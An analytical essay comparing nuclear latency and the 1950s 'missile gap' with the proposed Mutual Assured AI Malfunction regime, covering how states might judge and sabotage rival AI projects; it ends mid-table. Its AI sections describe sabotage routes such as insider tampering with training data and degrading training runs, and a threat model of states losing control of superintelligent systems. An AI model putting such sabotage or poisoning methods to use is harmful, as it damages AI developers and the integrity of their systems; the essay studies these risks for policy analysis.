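Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, catalogued 241 plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium, built in 31 countries between 1939 and 2012. They counted a state as latent if it was running at least one such plant, even a laboratory-scale one, and had not assembled a nuclear arsenal. They paired states as possible challengers and targets for each year from 1945 to 2000 and recorded whether the challenger started a militarised dispute, which can be anything from a threat to a war.

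In Fuhrmann and Tkach's model, with the other variables held at their averages, a latent target was nearly 40% less likely to face a dispute than a target without the technology. That reduction is relative, and the underlying risk is very small for most pairs of states in most years. The association remained when the model also accounted for active weapons programmes, which had no clear effect of their own on whether a state became a target. Fuhrmann and Tkach called their findings "far from definitive" and warned that they had shown a correlation without establishing a cause. Countries that can build enrichment plants may stay out of disputes for other reasons.

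Two years later, Mehta and Whitlark, in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They used a different design and looked at violent disputes. Latent states were no less likely to be targets, and they were more likely to face American sanctions and to start disputes themselves. Mehta and Whitlark predicted that latency would harm Iran's economy and security more than it helped them. The prediction has held so far, though it was about Iran under the limits of the 2015 nuclear deal, and Iran's programme later grew far beyond those limits.

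Both studies may be right. A rival might avoid threatening a latent state, which would reduce the number of disputes, but still use force when it thought the stakes were high enough. Violent disputes are also rarer, so a modest deterrent effect on them would be harder to detect. Mehta and Whitlark's measure is closer to the danger facing a state that worries about being bombed.

*Influence Without Arms* (Fuhrmann 2024) offers another way to reconcile the findings by separating states that were racing for a bomb from those that were not. Fuhrmann calls a programme unrestrained if the leadership has decided to build the bomb, has made it a high national priority with broad domestic support, and does not intend to turn back. His data covered about 250 sites in 33 countries. One of his tests followed pairs of rivals from 1946 to 2010 and measured the similarity of their foreign policies by their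 UN votes. He matched or weighted the pairs to make them comparable, then compared the change in votes after one rival became latent with the change in pairs where neither did.

If the newly latent state had a restrained programme, the rivals' policies became 8 to 12% more alike over at least the next six years. If it was racing to build a bomb, they became 10 to 32% less alike. Restrained states also faced fewer international crises, while unrestrained ones deterred rivals less reliably and ran a significant risk of preventive attack.

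UN votes are an indirect measure of deterrence, since a government can vote with a rival and still plan to bomb it. Fuhrmann also had to classify programmes by what the latent state was doing, although a rival acts on what it believes that state is doing. He acknowledged that even officials in the same government disagree about a rival's intentions, as Israeli officials have about Iran's. He came to treat the statistics as secondary to his twenty case studies.

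Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme even though Khamenei had apparently not ordered a bomb, which arguably made the programme restrained by Fuhrmann's definition. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* summarises the political scientist Tristan Volpe's argument that a state has most leverage when it can make fissile material but is not much closer to a bomb than that. Beyond that point, he argues, its promises of restraint are hard to believe, even though its threats are credible.

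None of these studies directly tests deterrence by doubt, because an operating plant that others know about is different from a weapon that might exist. Fuhrmann excluded Israel after 1967, reasoning that including it would probably make weaponless deterrence look more effective than it is. Iraq would count as having no latency in its ambiguous years because it had no working plants. Of the 31 countries in the 2015 study, 21 built at least one plant covertly, and a plant cannot influence rivals until they know about it.

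If anything, Fuhrmann's results favour openness. Restraint helps a state only if its rivals can see that restraint, which is harder when the state keeps inspectors out. Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, again named Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as particularly well placed to benefit from latency. All three accept international inspection of their plants.

### How gaps become worst-case estimates

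When inspectors or spies cannot see part of a programme, analysts still have to judge what is there. An analyst who misses a real weapon may share the blame for a catastrophe, whereas a false alarm may lead only to wasted spending and may take years to come to light. Leaders face similar incentives, because opponents will accuse them of leaving the country exposed if they underestimate a threat.

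Suppose that missing a weapon would do twenty times as much harm as a false alarm. Raising the alarm is then the better choice if the chance that the weapon exists is above one in 21, or about 5%. It can be sensible to prepare for a 5% danger, but if the warning reaches leaders without the percentage, they can mistake a precaution for a finding. The American estimate of Iraq's weapons in October 2002 lost much of its uncertainty in this way.

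Analysts may also treat secrecy as evidence that a state is armed, but refusing inspection suggests this only to the extent that armed states refuse more often than unarmed ones. For example, a rival might see a 30% chance that a state is armed and expect an armed state to refuse inspectors 90% of the time. If it thinks an unarmed state would refuse only 10% of the time, a refusal raises its estimate to 79%. If it recognises that an unarmed state would refuse 80% of the time, the estimate rises only to 33%.

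A state that has just been bombed has strong reasons to keep its capabilities secret even if it is unarmed, so its secrecy should be weak evidence that it is armed. But the rival must believe the state's fear is genuine to reason this way, and a rival that bombed the state out of distrust may not believe that.

A failed search can be equally hard to interpret. Finding nothing is weak evidence of absence when the searchers could see very little, and stronger evidence when they could see more. Analysts who assume that a clever opponent would leave no trace cannot learn from a failed search, however much the searchers could see.

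### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and a few weeks later it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union was building a dangerous lead in ICBMs, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged that belief.

American analysts could monitor test firings and had photographs of the test range, so they knew a good deal about the missile itself, but they knew very little about how many the Soviet Union was making or where it was putting them. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) records that in December 1957 analysts thought the Soviet Union could have 500 in service at some point between mid-1960 and mid-1961. *SNIE 11-10-57*, the estimate in question, "arbitrarily defined" a substantial capability as 500 missiles and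 then judged when the Soviet Union could reach it, so the number did not come from a count.

Later estimates fell slowly at first. In February 1960, analysts projected 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961. According to Gresham, a 1961 estimate gave a figure of 50 to 100 operational missiles. That September, after new intelligence came in, the figure fell to between 10 and 25, which was still somewhat high. According to a later American estimate published by the State Department, the Soviet Union had deployed its first type of ICBM at only four launchers, all at one complex.

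| When analysts made the estimate | Period it described | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Mid-1960 to mid-1961 | 500 missiles possible |
| February 1960 | Mid-1961 | 140–200 launchers |
| Mid-1961 | Mid-1961 | 50–100 missiles |
| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |
| Later finding | Total deployment of the first type | 4 launchers |

The February 1960 projection was therefore at least 35 times too high. The Soviet Union had apparently decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of these cumbersome missiles and wait for a better type. Analysts had assumed a large, steady build-up because the Soviet Union seemed capable of one and had much to gain from it. They had no firm evidence of deployment, but they could not watch most of the country, so they did not conclude that there was none.

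In a draft briefing note of February 1961, Sherman Kent, a senior CIA official, wrote that the evidence on ICBM production and deployment was so poor that analysts would have preferred to make no numerical estimate. They made one because the ICBM was the one threat the United States had no answer to, and defence planners needed figures. Wide consultation did not correct the error. In 1958–59 the CIA asked 40 outside advisers for their views, and the agencies shared their evidence and recorded their disagreements. The Air Force often argued for higher numbers and the Army for lower ones. Each service had an interest in the answer. The Air Force, for example, operated America's bombers and long-range missiles.

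The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous", which is too generous to the later ones. In April 1960 an American working group concluded that the test range at Tyuratam was the only operational Soviet ICBM site. This contradicted the projection of 140 to 200 launchers, which was still essentially unchanged at the presidential election that November. British analysts worked from very similar raw intelligence but estimated the ICBM force more accurately because they started from different assumptions. Their assumptions were not always better, and they did relatively poorly on shorter-range Soviet missiles.

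The United States responded to the supposed missile gap by starting or accelerating about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once, Bird and Bird report in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. The head of its Strategic Air Command pressed for roughly 10,000 Minuteman missiles, about ten times as many as the country eventually built. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) argues that the episode influenced the very close election of 1960 and set patterns in the arms race that outlasted the Cold War. Sputnik and the successful missile tests would have prompted some of this spending even if the estimates had been accurate.

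By 1961 the real gap favoured the United States, and its discovery exposed Khrushchev's bluff as a crisis over Berlin neared its height. The bluff had made him look stronger than he was for a few years, but it had also helped to justify a larger American arsenal.

Exaggerated estimates of the Soviet ICBM force did not lead to an American attack. The Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons, and bombers and missiles that could reach America's allies, so its retaliation could have been devastating even without ICBMs. Iraq in 2003 had nothing comparable. Overestimating a rival's weapons makes a strike more tempting to a state that expects to escape serious retaliation; otherwise, building more weapons of its own is the safer response.

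## A proposed AI deterrence regime that depends on seeing a rival's progress

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They think that rivals can already disable each other's largest AI projects and have strong reasons to do so, and that governments should try to make this situation more stable. Under MAIM, a government would decide whether to sabotage a rival's project based on how advanced it believed the project was. It may have to guess, as American analysts did in 1960 when they estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union had built.

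### Why a state might sabotage a rival's project

The proposal concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state with sole control of such a system could invent weapons faster than anyone else. The state might learn to track nuclear submarines, find every mobile missile launcher or intercept incoming missiles, and any of these would weaken the nuclear retaliation that now protects its rivals. It might also lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whether they expect it to succeed or fail.

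Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a human. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. A lead of a few months could then become too large for a rival to close.

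In Baliga and Sjöström's attack rule, these fears raise *d*, the harm of leaving a rival alone, which makes doubt more likely to provoke an attack. Nuclear weapons reduce this risk by lowering the attacker's gain, much as the artillery near Seoul did, because a nuclear-armed state could retaliate even if its AI project had achieved nothing. They protect less against sabotage that the victim cannot trace.

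### From spying to strikes

A state would probably start with espionage, for example by hacking the phones or workplace messages of a rival's AI researchers. Covert sabotage would come next. An insider might tamper with the training data, or hackers might degrade a training run so that the finished system performed badly. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm aimed at Iran's enrichment programme. If covert sabotage failed, the state could openly attack power plants or data-centre cooling systems with cyberweapons, then bomb the data centres, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary.

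They also doubt that a state could protect a project against all of these attacks. No current defence can shield an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and would raise the project's total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and the centre would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal staff. Iran's tunnels at Isfahan kept its uranium out of reach of American bombs, but stored uranium does not need the power and cooling that a giant computer does.

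Several measures are meant to stop sabotage from growing into war. Rivals would make clear in advance how they might escalate, so nobody mistook a limited cyberattack for the start of something larger. They would keep advanced chips away from smugglers, build data centres far from cities, and develop better cyberweapons so they rarely needed missiles. They would also agree not to fortify their data centres, because even a rumour of fortification could lead rivals to think a state was preparing a bid for dominance.

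The last measure is transparency. States would use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would help them tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs ordinary consumer services. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might eventually carry out these inspections and report whether a project complied, without revealing its secrets.

### What each side has to know

In nuclear deterrence, a government retaliates after an attack it can see, but under MAIM it acts earlier, based on its judgement of a project that has not yet produced anything dangerous. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a state can expect sabotage if "any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". A harmless project is therefore safe from sabotage only if every capable rival believes it is harmless.

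The threat must also come with reassurance, which Fuhrmann considers essential to deterrence. Rivals cannot reassure a state that is holding back if they cannot see that it is doing so. They must also judge when to act, which Bas and Coe's model shows is hard when a programme is hidden.

A saboteur would also need to know whether its sabotage had worked. Training runs often turn out unpredictably even without interference, which helps hide sabotage. But this unpredictability could also leave the saboteur unsure how much damage it had done, and could lead a government to blame a rival for an ordinary failure.

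Hendrycks and colleagues were fairly confident that states could see enough of their rivals' progress. They thought satellites could easily detect undeclared data centres and that spies could get into most AI companies. They called computing power, or compute, "the most robust tracker of AI capabilities", and cited a correlation of over 95% between the compute used to build a model and its scores on standard tests.

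### Missed threats and false alarms

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold challenged this confidence. He warned that the United States might fail to notice that a Chinese company had adopted a powerful new model design, in which case China might reach superintelligence first. The United States might also mistake China's stockpiling of advanced chips for a bid for dominance, and sabotage what was really a national cloud-computing service.

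An example with invented numbers shows how the two errors depend on the quality of intelligence. Suppose that 10% of the projects that worry a state are dangerous, and that missing a dangerous one would do five times as much harm as attacking a harmless one. An attack is then worthwhile if the chance of danger is above about 17%. If the state's intelligence service is right 80% of the time, a report of danger raises the chance from 10% to 31%, so the state attacks, even though more than two-thirds of such attacks hit harmless projects.

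| How often the intelligence service is right | Dangerous projects it misses | Attacks that hit harmless projects |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 69% |
| 95% | 5% | 32% |

Now suppose the state fears permanent domination and thinks that missing a dangerous project would be 100 times worse than attacking a harmless one. It will attack if it thinks the chance that a project is dangerous is above about 1%. With intelligence that is right 80% of the time, even a reassuring report leaves the chance at 2.7%, so the state attacks whatever its spies report. With intelligence that is right 95% of the time, a reassuring report lowers the chance to 0.6% and the state holds off, so a harmless project is safe from such a state only if the state has very good intelligence.

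Arnold gives four reasons to expect poor intelligence. Chips and data centres are relatively easy to see, but progress also depends on algorithms, model designs and more efficient use of data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than leading American models. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

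Progress may also come too suddenly for spies to notice and governments to respond. A rival would have to watch many companies, including at least a dozen in the United States, and some of them work at several sites. Finally, spying can increase tension, because an agent who can measure a company's progress can probably steal its methods.

Arnold expects states to spread false information that understates their progress, since rivals are less likely to sabotage a state that seems to be behind. Khrushchev had the opposite incentive when he exaggerated his missile force. But if everyone knows that states gain by looking weak, a state that really is behind will have trouble proving it. A rival that uncovers one such deception may also distrust later evidence of weakness, as American analysts did after Iraq's 1995 disclosures.

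### Where to draw the line, and when to act

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, tested the proposal against conditions for successful deterrence. The team argued that a deterrent needs a red line that others can monitor and that a state must cross to do what is forbidden. Hendrycks had suggested fully automated AI research as one such line. The team objected that a government that waited until a rival reached that point would have almost no time to respond.

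The line is also hard to locate. AI systems take over research gradually, so a state can advance in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. A company that sets out to build a better programming assistant will probably also build a better AI researcher. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. They can also make a finished model considerably more capable with further training and added software, so an inspector's findings may soon be out of date.

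MIRI found the plan for inspections circular. States would gain access by threatening sabotage if a rival crossed a line, but without access they could not tell whether it had. They could instead threaten targets unrelated to AI, but the rival would have good reason to resist this as blackmail.

MIRI's team also doubted that sabotage would do more than delay a project. A developer can return to a copy saved before the damage, and even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. If a strike removes only a small share of the threat (a low *r*), a single strike is less tempting, but a state that still felt threatened might choose larger targets. MIRI's team would prefer to draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the gathering of large amounts of compute, which outsiders could monitor more easily. Drawing it there would delay some of the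 benefits of advanced AI.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, worry that governments may underreact to a rival's AI project as well as overreact. Even a rival that could watch a project openly might not be able to tell how dangerous the resulting system was. Its leaders would need to be very confident that AI was about to make them powerless before they risked a war over it. Most governments also regard training an AI model as normal and missile strikes on data centres as outrageous. A state might therefore win the race while its rivals were still arguing about what they had seen.

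Wildeford and Delaney also describe an alternative that amounts to capability ambiguity. The United States could reject MAIM, harden its AI projects, threaten massive retaliation, and deliberately make it hard for an enemy to judge its progress or choose targets. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that many of these objections apply to any race for superintelligence. They argue that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would push frightened states towards early attacks with or without MAIM, and that MAIM at least proposes ways to reduce the danger. This is a fair answer to critics who blame the proposal for the whole problem, but it does not show that states would agree to inspections in time.

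They report that in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving rivals time to disrupt it. If it went faster, states could use the same inspections to enforce earlier lines. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be.

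That example concerns doubt about how a state would respond. Hendrycks and Khoja defend that kind of doubt but warn against doubt about what capabilities a state has, since they think an "opaque, heavily hardened race" would bring panic and uncontrolled escalation. In their view, a state that fortified its projects and rejected transparency despite growing pressure would confirm that its intentions were hostile. But a harmless project might also refuse inspection, because AI companies have commercial reasons for secrecy and a state that had been attacked would have further reasons.

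They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which also aim to disrupt a project before it succeeds. The comparison has become less reassuring since they made it in September 2025. Inspectors have still not returned to the bombed sites, so the attackers know less about Iran's uranium than they did before the strikes, and a second war followed within months.

### The danger of a long wait

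In her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger comes from a long "pre-AGI zone", the years before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. She uses the term AGI for a system that can reason, learn and plan across many fields. Until then, states will be unsure what their rivals can do, what they intend and what would provoke them. Much of the debate instead concerns the later moment when one state is about to pull ahead.

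Her argument builds on the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself frighten another that cannot tell whether they are defensive. Each side then assumes the worst and builds up its forces, and either may decide that it is safer to strike early than to fall behind. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union had repeated crises while deeply unsure of each other. AI could create even more uncertainty, because outsiders can count missiles but cannot easily see datasets, private code or what a company is running on its computers.

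Kreps concludes that a faster race could be safer if it were also more transparent. It would be enough for governments and competing companies to see test results, the scale of training and similar signs of progress, and she does not expect states to publish everything. She also hopes that AGI itself would help leaders predict how a crisis might unfold.

The argument depends heavily on transparency, and Kreps concedes that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it opens up while its rival stays secret. Miles Brundage, writing in the same volume, thinks speed is itself a danger because competitors cut corners on safety and security. A fast, secret race would have both dangers. Kreps also assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Progress since then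 has been much closer to Brundage's forecast, so the uncertain period may be shorter than Kreps feared, but there may also be less time to arrange the openness she wants.

### How well outsiders can judge AI progress now

Recent disclosures have weakened the case for using compute to track capabilities. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported that recent gains had come mostly from better algorithms, and that public estimates of the compute behind Anthropic's Claude models had typically been too high. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set performance records.

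Anthropic earlier supported 10²⁶ operations as a starting point for regulation in California. It now recommends a limit one-tenth as high, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, warned that the higher limit could miss some capable models, though he still considers compute an important foundation of AI research.

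In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the announcement led one outsider, Vladimir Nesov, to roughly halve his estimate of the hardware behind one group of Claude models, from the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to about 25,000. He noted that Anthropic's strongest models may still have needed more than 10²⁶ operations. Another participant inferred that covert AI projects would be easier than planners had assumed. An intelligence service that overestimates how much compute a dangerous model needs will look for data centres that are too large, and may miss a smaller project. During the missile gap, analysts made the opposite mistake and overestimated a rival they had too little evidence about.

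Companies could publish better measures, but these can mislead too. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both released figures for pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before its later training. Loss does not measure the effect of that later training, which can be large. Radar Digital reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than the company's o3 but a much lower score, 137 against 149.

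Even outsiders with unusual access have struggled to reach firm conclusions about an AI developer's progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked inside Anthropic for more than eleven weeks to study how fast the company was improving its models. METR interviewed about fifteen staff and used internal data on tests, compute and AI use. It estimated that progress on Anthropic's capability index since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

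METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help competitors, so the public could not check it. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together. A foreign government that stole this evidence therefore could not tell from it alone how far the company had got.

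A company's public account of its progress can also differ from its private one. In August 2026 Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic called it plausible in the private version of the same document that the speed-up exceeded that factor. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If a company and its chosen evaluator can disagree about a threshold the company set, rival governments would probably find it even harder to agree on when one of them had crossed a red line.

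Outsiders also can't see unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Wildeford's point that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than their public ones. Someone looking only at public models could see one jump in ability and otherwise a steady pace, because the acceleration becomes clear only when internal models are included. Testing public models is also becoming less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

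Outsiders had some evidence of rapid progress. METR's result did not surprise Mowshowitz, because the companies had been warning of such progress and published trends also suggested it. But many informed people, including METR's own staff, had not expected so much acceleration. Even accurate public statements may fail to persuade, since companies have commercial and political reasons to make them.

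Anthropic itself says that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs". Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee it, and how the company divides its compute. The company also promises access for independent evaluators. These steps would help other governments judge Anthropic, but they are voluntary, and a state secretly trying to pull ahead would have no reason to copy them.

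Most of this evidence concerns what the public can learn about American companies, chiefly Anthropic. Intelligence services can also recruit insiders and hack networks, and Arnold thinks security at American labs is poor enough to make that fairly easy for China. These services may well know about unreleased models the public has never heard of. They would still have to work out what those models could do and how soon much better ones would follow, which METR could not settle even with the company's cooperation.

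## Would an attacked AI power be safer if it hid its progress?

A state that has attacked a rival's AI project has to judge both how advanced the project was and what survived. No government has openly attacked a project to build the most advanced AI, so nobody knows how the victim would behave. But Iran struck commercial data centres in 2026, and their owner's statements show how much outsiders could learn about the damage.

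### What Amazon disclosed after Iran's strikes

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, a fire broke out at a data centre in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing division. The company told customers that "objects" had struck the building. According to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, it did not confirm an Iranian attack and referred reporters to its status page.

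The next day AWS said that drones had directly struck two of its sites in the UAE and that another had landed near a third site, in Bahrain. w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* called this statement a significant departure from the earlier wording. Fortune (2026) quoted AWS as reporting structural damage, disrupted power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) added that the company expected a prolonged recovery. The attack knocked out two of the three "availability zones", or separate parts of AWS's network, in the UAE. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, considers this the first confirmed military attack on one of the very largest cloud companies.

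AWS could not have kept the attack secret for long, because customers began reporting failures the same day. The full extent of the damage took much longer to emerge. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that AWS did not announce until 15 September that it could not restore data stored only in one of the UAE zones. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline, with damage in several zones. Most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or copies of data they could still reach.

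Amazon said much less in July. On the 21st, Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced that cruise missiles had destroyed what they called Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent evidence for the claim, and Amazon did not comment. AWS's status page listed the region as unavailable, but the region had been offline for months and the last public update was from 30 April. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the missiles had hit anything. Nothing suggests that Amazon stayed silent to deter another attack.

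The Revolutionary Guards said they attacked Amazon because it supported the US military, and the sites served ordinary businesses, so these strikes differ from an attempt to stop an AI project. But Iran has threatened a much larger target, Stargate UAE, a planned $30 billion AI data centre in Abu Dhabi backed by OpenAI and other companies. By September the UAE was considering underground data centres, according to *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* (Tom's Hardware).

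### A strike on an AI project

Imagine a state whose leading AI developer trains its models at three large sites. A rival, fearing that the developer is about to gain a decisive lead, wrecks the power and cooling equipment at the biggest site in the middle of a training run. Satellite pictures show burnt transformers and a damaged roof, but not how many chips still work, whether staff had saved a copy of the unfinished model elsewhere, or whether an older model can already break into the rival's networks.

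The rival now has to decide whether to attack again. Under the adjusted version of Baliga and Sjöström's attack rule, it attacks if *a* > *p*(*c* − *rd*). Here *p* is the chance that a dangerous AI capability survived, *c* is the harm that capability could do in retaliation, *d* is the harm of leaving the project alone, and *r* is the share of that harm another strike would prevent. The term *a* combines all the other advantages and disadvantages of attacking, including retaliation with ordinary weapons.

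The numbers below are invented to show how the rule works.

| What may have survived | *c* | *d* | *r* | Threshold if *p* is 0.1 | Threshold if *p* is 0.5 | Threshold if *p* is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unfinished project | 1 | 20 | 0.5 | −0.9 | −4.5 | −8.1 |
| A usable system spread over many sites | 15 | 20 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| A usable system at one known site | 15 | 20 | 0.9 | −0.3 | −1.5 | −2.7 |
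| A usable, dispersed system whose owner might dominate the rival for good | 15 | 100 | 0.3 | −1.5 | −7.5 | −13.5 |

An unfinished project can do almost nothing to an attacker, so a rival that is unsure whether the project survived has reason to strike again. At a threshold of −4.5, the rival attacks even if the strike would leave it 4 worse off for other reasons, such as lost trade. A usable, dispersed system discourages an attack, because the rival then needs a gain of more than 4.5 to make one worthwhile. Raising *p* strengthens both effects.

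With these values of *c* and *d*, doubt protects the unfinished project only if another strike would remove less than 5% of the danger, while it protects the usable system as long as a strike would remove less than 75%. The usable system loses this protection if *d* rises above 50, because the rival then fears the system's growth more than retaliation.

In the scenario, the rival does not know which kind of project it faces. If it sees a 50% chance that something dangerous survived, and a 20% chance that any survivor is usable and dispersed, the threshold averages −2.7. If the second chance is 80%, the average is 2.7. Hiding everything switches from provoking the rival to deterring it when that chance passes 50%, so it helps only if the rival thinks a usable system is more likely than an unfinished one. That condition is hard to meet, because a state that wants to stop a project will usually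 try to attack before the project is finished.

### Why hiding might work

An attack on buildings may leave the most valuable part of an AI project intact. A trained model consists largely of its weights, a large set of numbers that staff can copy to other sites. AWS's customers recovered from copies of their data, but AWS could not restore data it had held in only one zone. Similarly, a developer with good backups would lose computers and time but keep its models.

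The attacker would also struggle to find out what its attack had achieved. AWS had access to its own buildings but took six months to announce that some of the data could not be recovered. The continuing war and commercial caution may partly explain the delay. Even so, an attacker relying on satellites and intercepted messages would probably know less than the owner, at least at first.

Dispersing an AI power's computing would make another strike less useful. MIRI's technical governance team points out that a developer may spread its computing across different kinds of hardware run by different organisations, which makes it hard to disable all at once. If malicious software started destroying chips, operators could limit the damage by switching off the power. In tabletop exercises the team describes, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides kept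 advancing, though more slowly, and the team had not encountered an exercise in which sabotage or even missile strikes halted development. These exercises are a small sample, and their results depend on what the players and organisers think is realistic.

Finally, the state might have a cyber capability it could use immediately. An older model that had already found flaws in the rival's power grid would still be dangerous after the newest training run had stopped. The rival could not rule this out, and cautious leaders might not risk a blackout at home to gain another few months' delay. MIRI's team accepts that deep uncertainty can make governments cautious in this way, though it can also lead them to assume the worst.

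These arguments work best for a finished model, which needs far less computing to run than to train. A state can hide a copy of the model and enough chips to run it. Hiding the computing needed to train the next one would be much harder, since a site like Stargate UAE would draw about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Kaplan's figures suggest that some leading models needed less computing than outsiders had assumed, so a smaller hidden project might still matter. But hiding will generally protect what a state has already built better than its ability to build something more advanced, which its rival fears most.

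### Why hiding might bring another attack

An unfinished model is a poor deterrent, however well the state hides its progress, because it cannot break into a network or design a weapon until it works. A rival that fears how powerful the finished model may be therefore has a reason to attack while retaliation would still be weak. After a first attack, the rival has more reason to strike again soon, because the victim now has a motive for revenge and may be hurrying to finish the model.

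Uncertainty can also increase the fear of a sudden lead. In AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold describes a government that has signs a rival is nearing a breakthrough but cannot confirm them. It can wait for better information, or it can attack because it believes retaliation would be less bad than permanent domination by its rival. Each side knows the other is reasoning this way, so each may decide to strike first. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage writes that a government may also feel it must attack first if it believes its rival will soon be able to neutralise its nuclear deterrent.

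The rival might be wrong about all this. Karl Mueller, another contributor to that volume, argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more to stability than what AI can do. A state that hides its progress gives up one of its few ways to correct those beliefs.

Sensible precautions after an attack can resemble a crash programme. The government might move researchers to guarded sites, stop them from publishing, buy replacement chips in secret and put soldiers around its data centres. A state preparing a bid for dominance would do the same. Hendrycks and colleagues raised this concern about a US congressional commission's proposal for a "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence. They expected satellites to spot such a project easily and China to respond before it succeeded. An attacked state that tried to hide everything could cause the same alarm, because its rival would see the guards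 and the construction but not what the project was doing.

Secrecy by an AI power that has been attacked is only weak evidence that it is seeking dominance, as it would be for a country whose nuclear programme had been bombed. But the attacker's leaders would have political reasons not to admit that their attack had caused the secrecy.

The case against hiding progress is stronger for a state that has only an unfinished project. The state has no means of retaliation to hide, and its rival has a reason to strike again because it fears what the project might become. Secrecy is easier to defend when the state has a finished, dispersed system and its rival fears retaliation more than permanent domination.

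### Four ways to respond

The attacked state could hide everything, hide only the locations of what survived, admit its losses, or let outsiders verify a few important facts.

| Response | What the attacker would probably infer | What it would probably do next |
|---|---|---|
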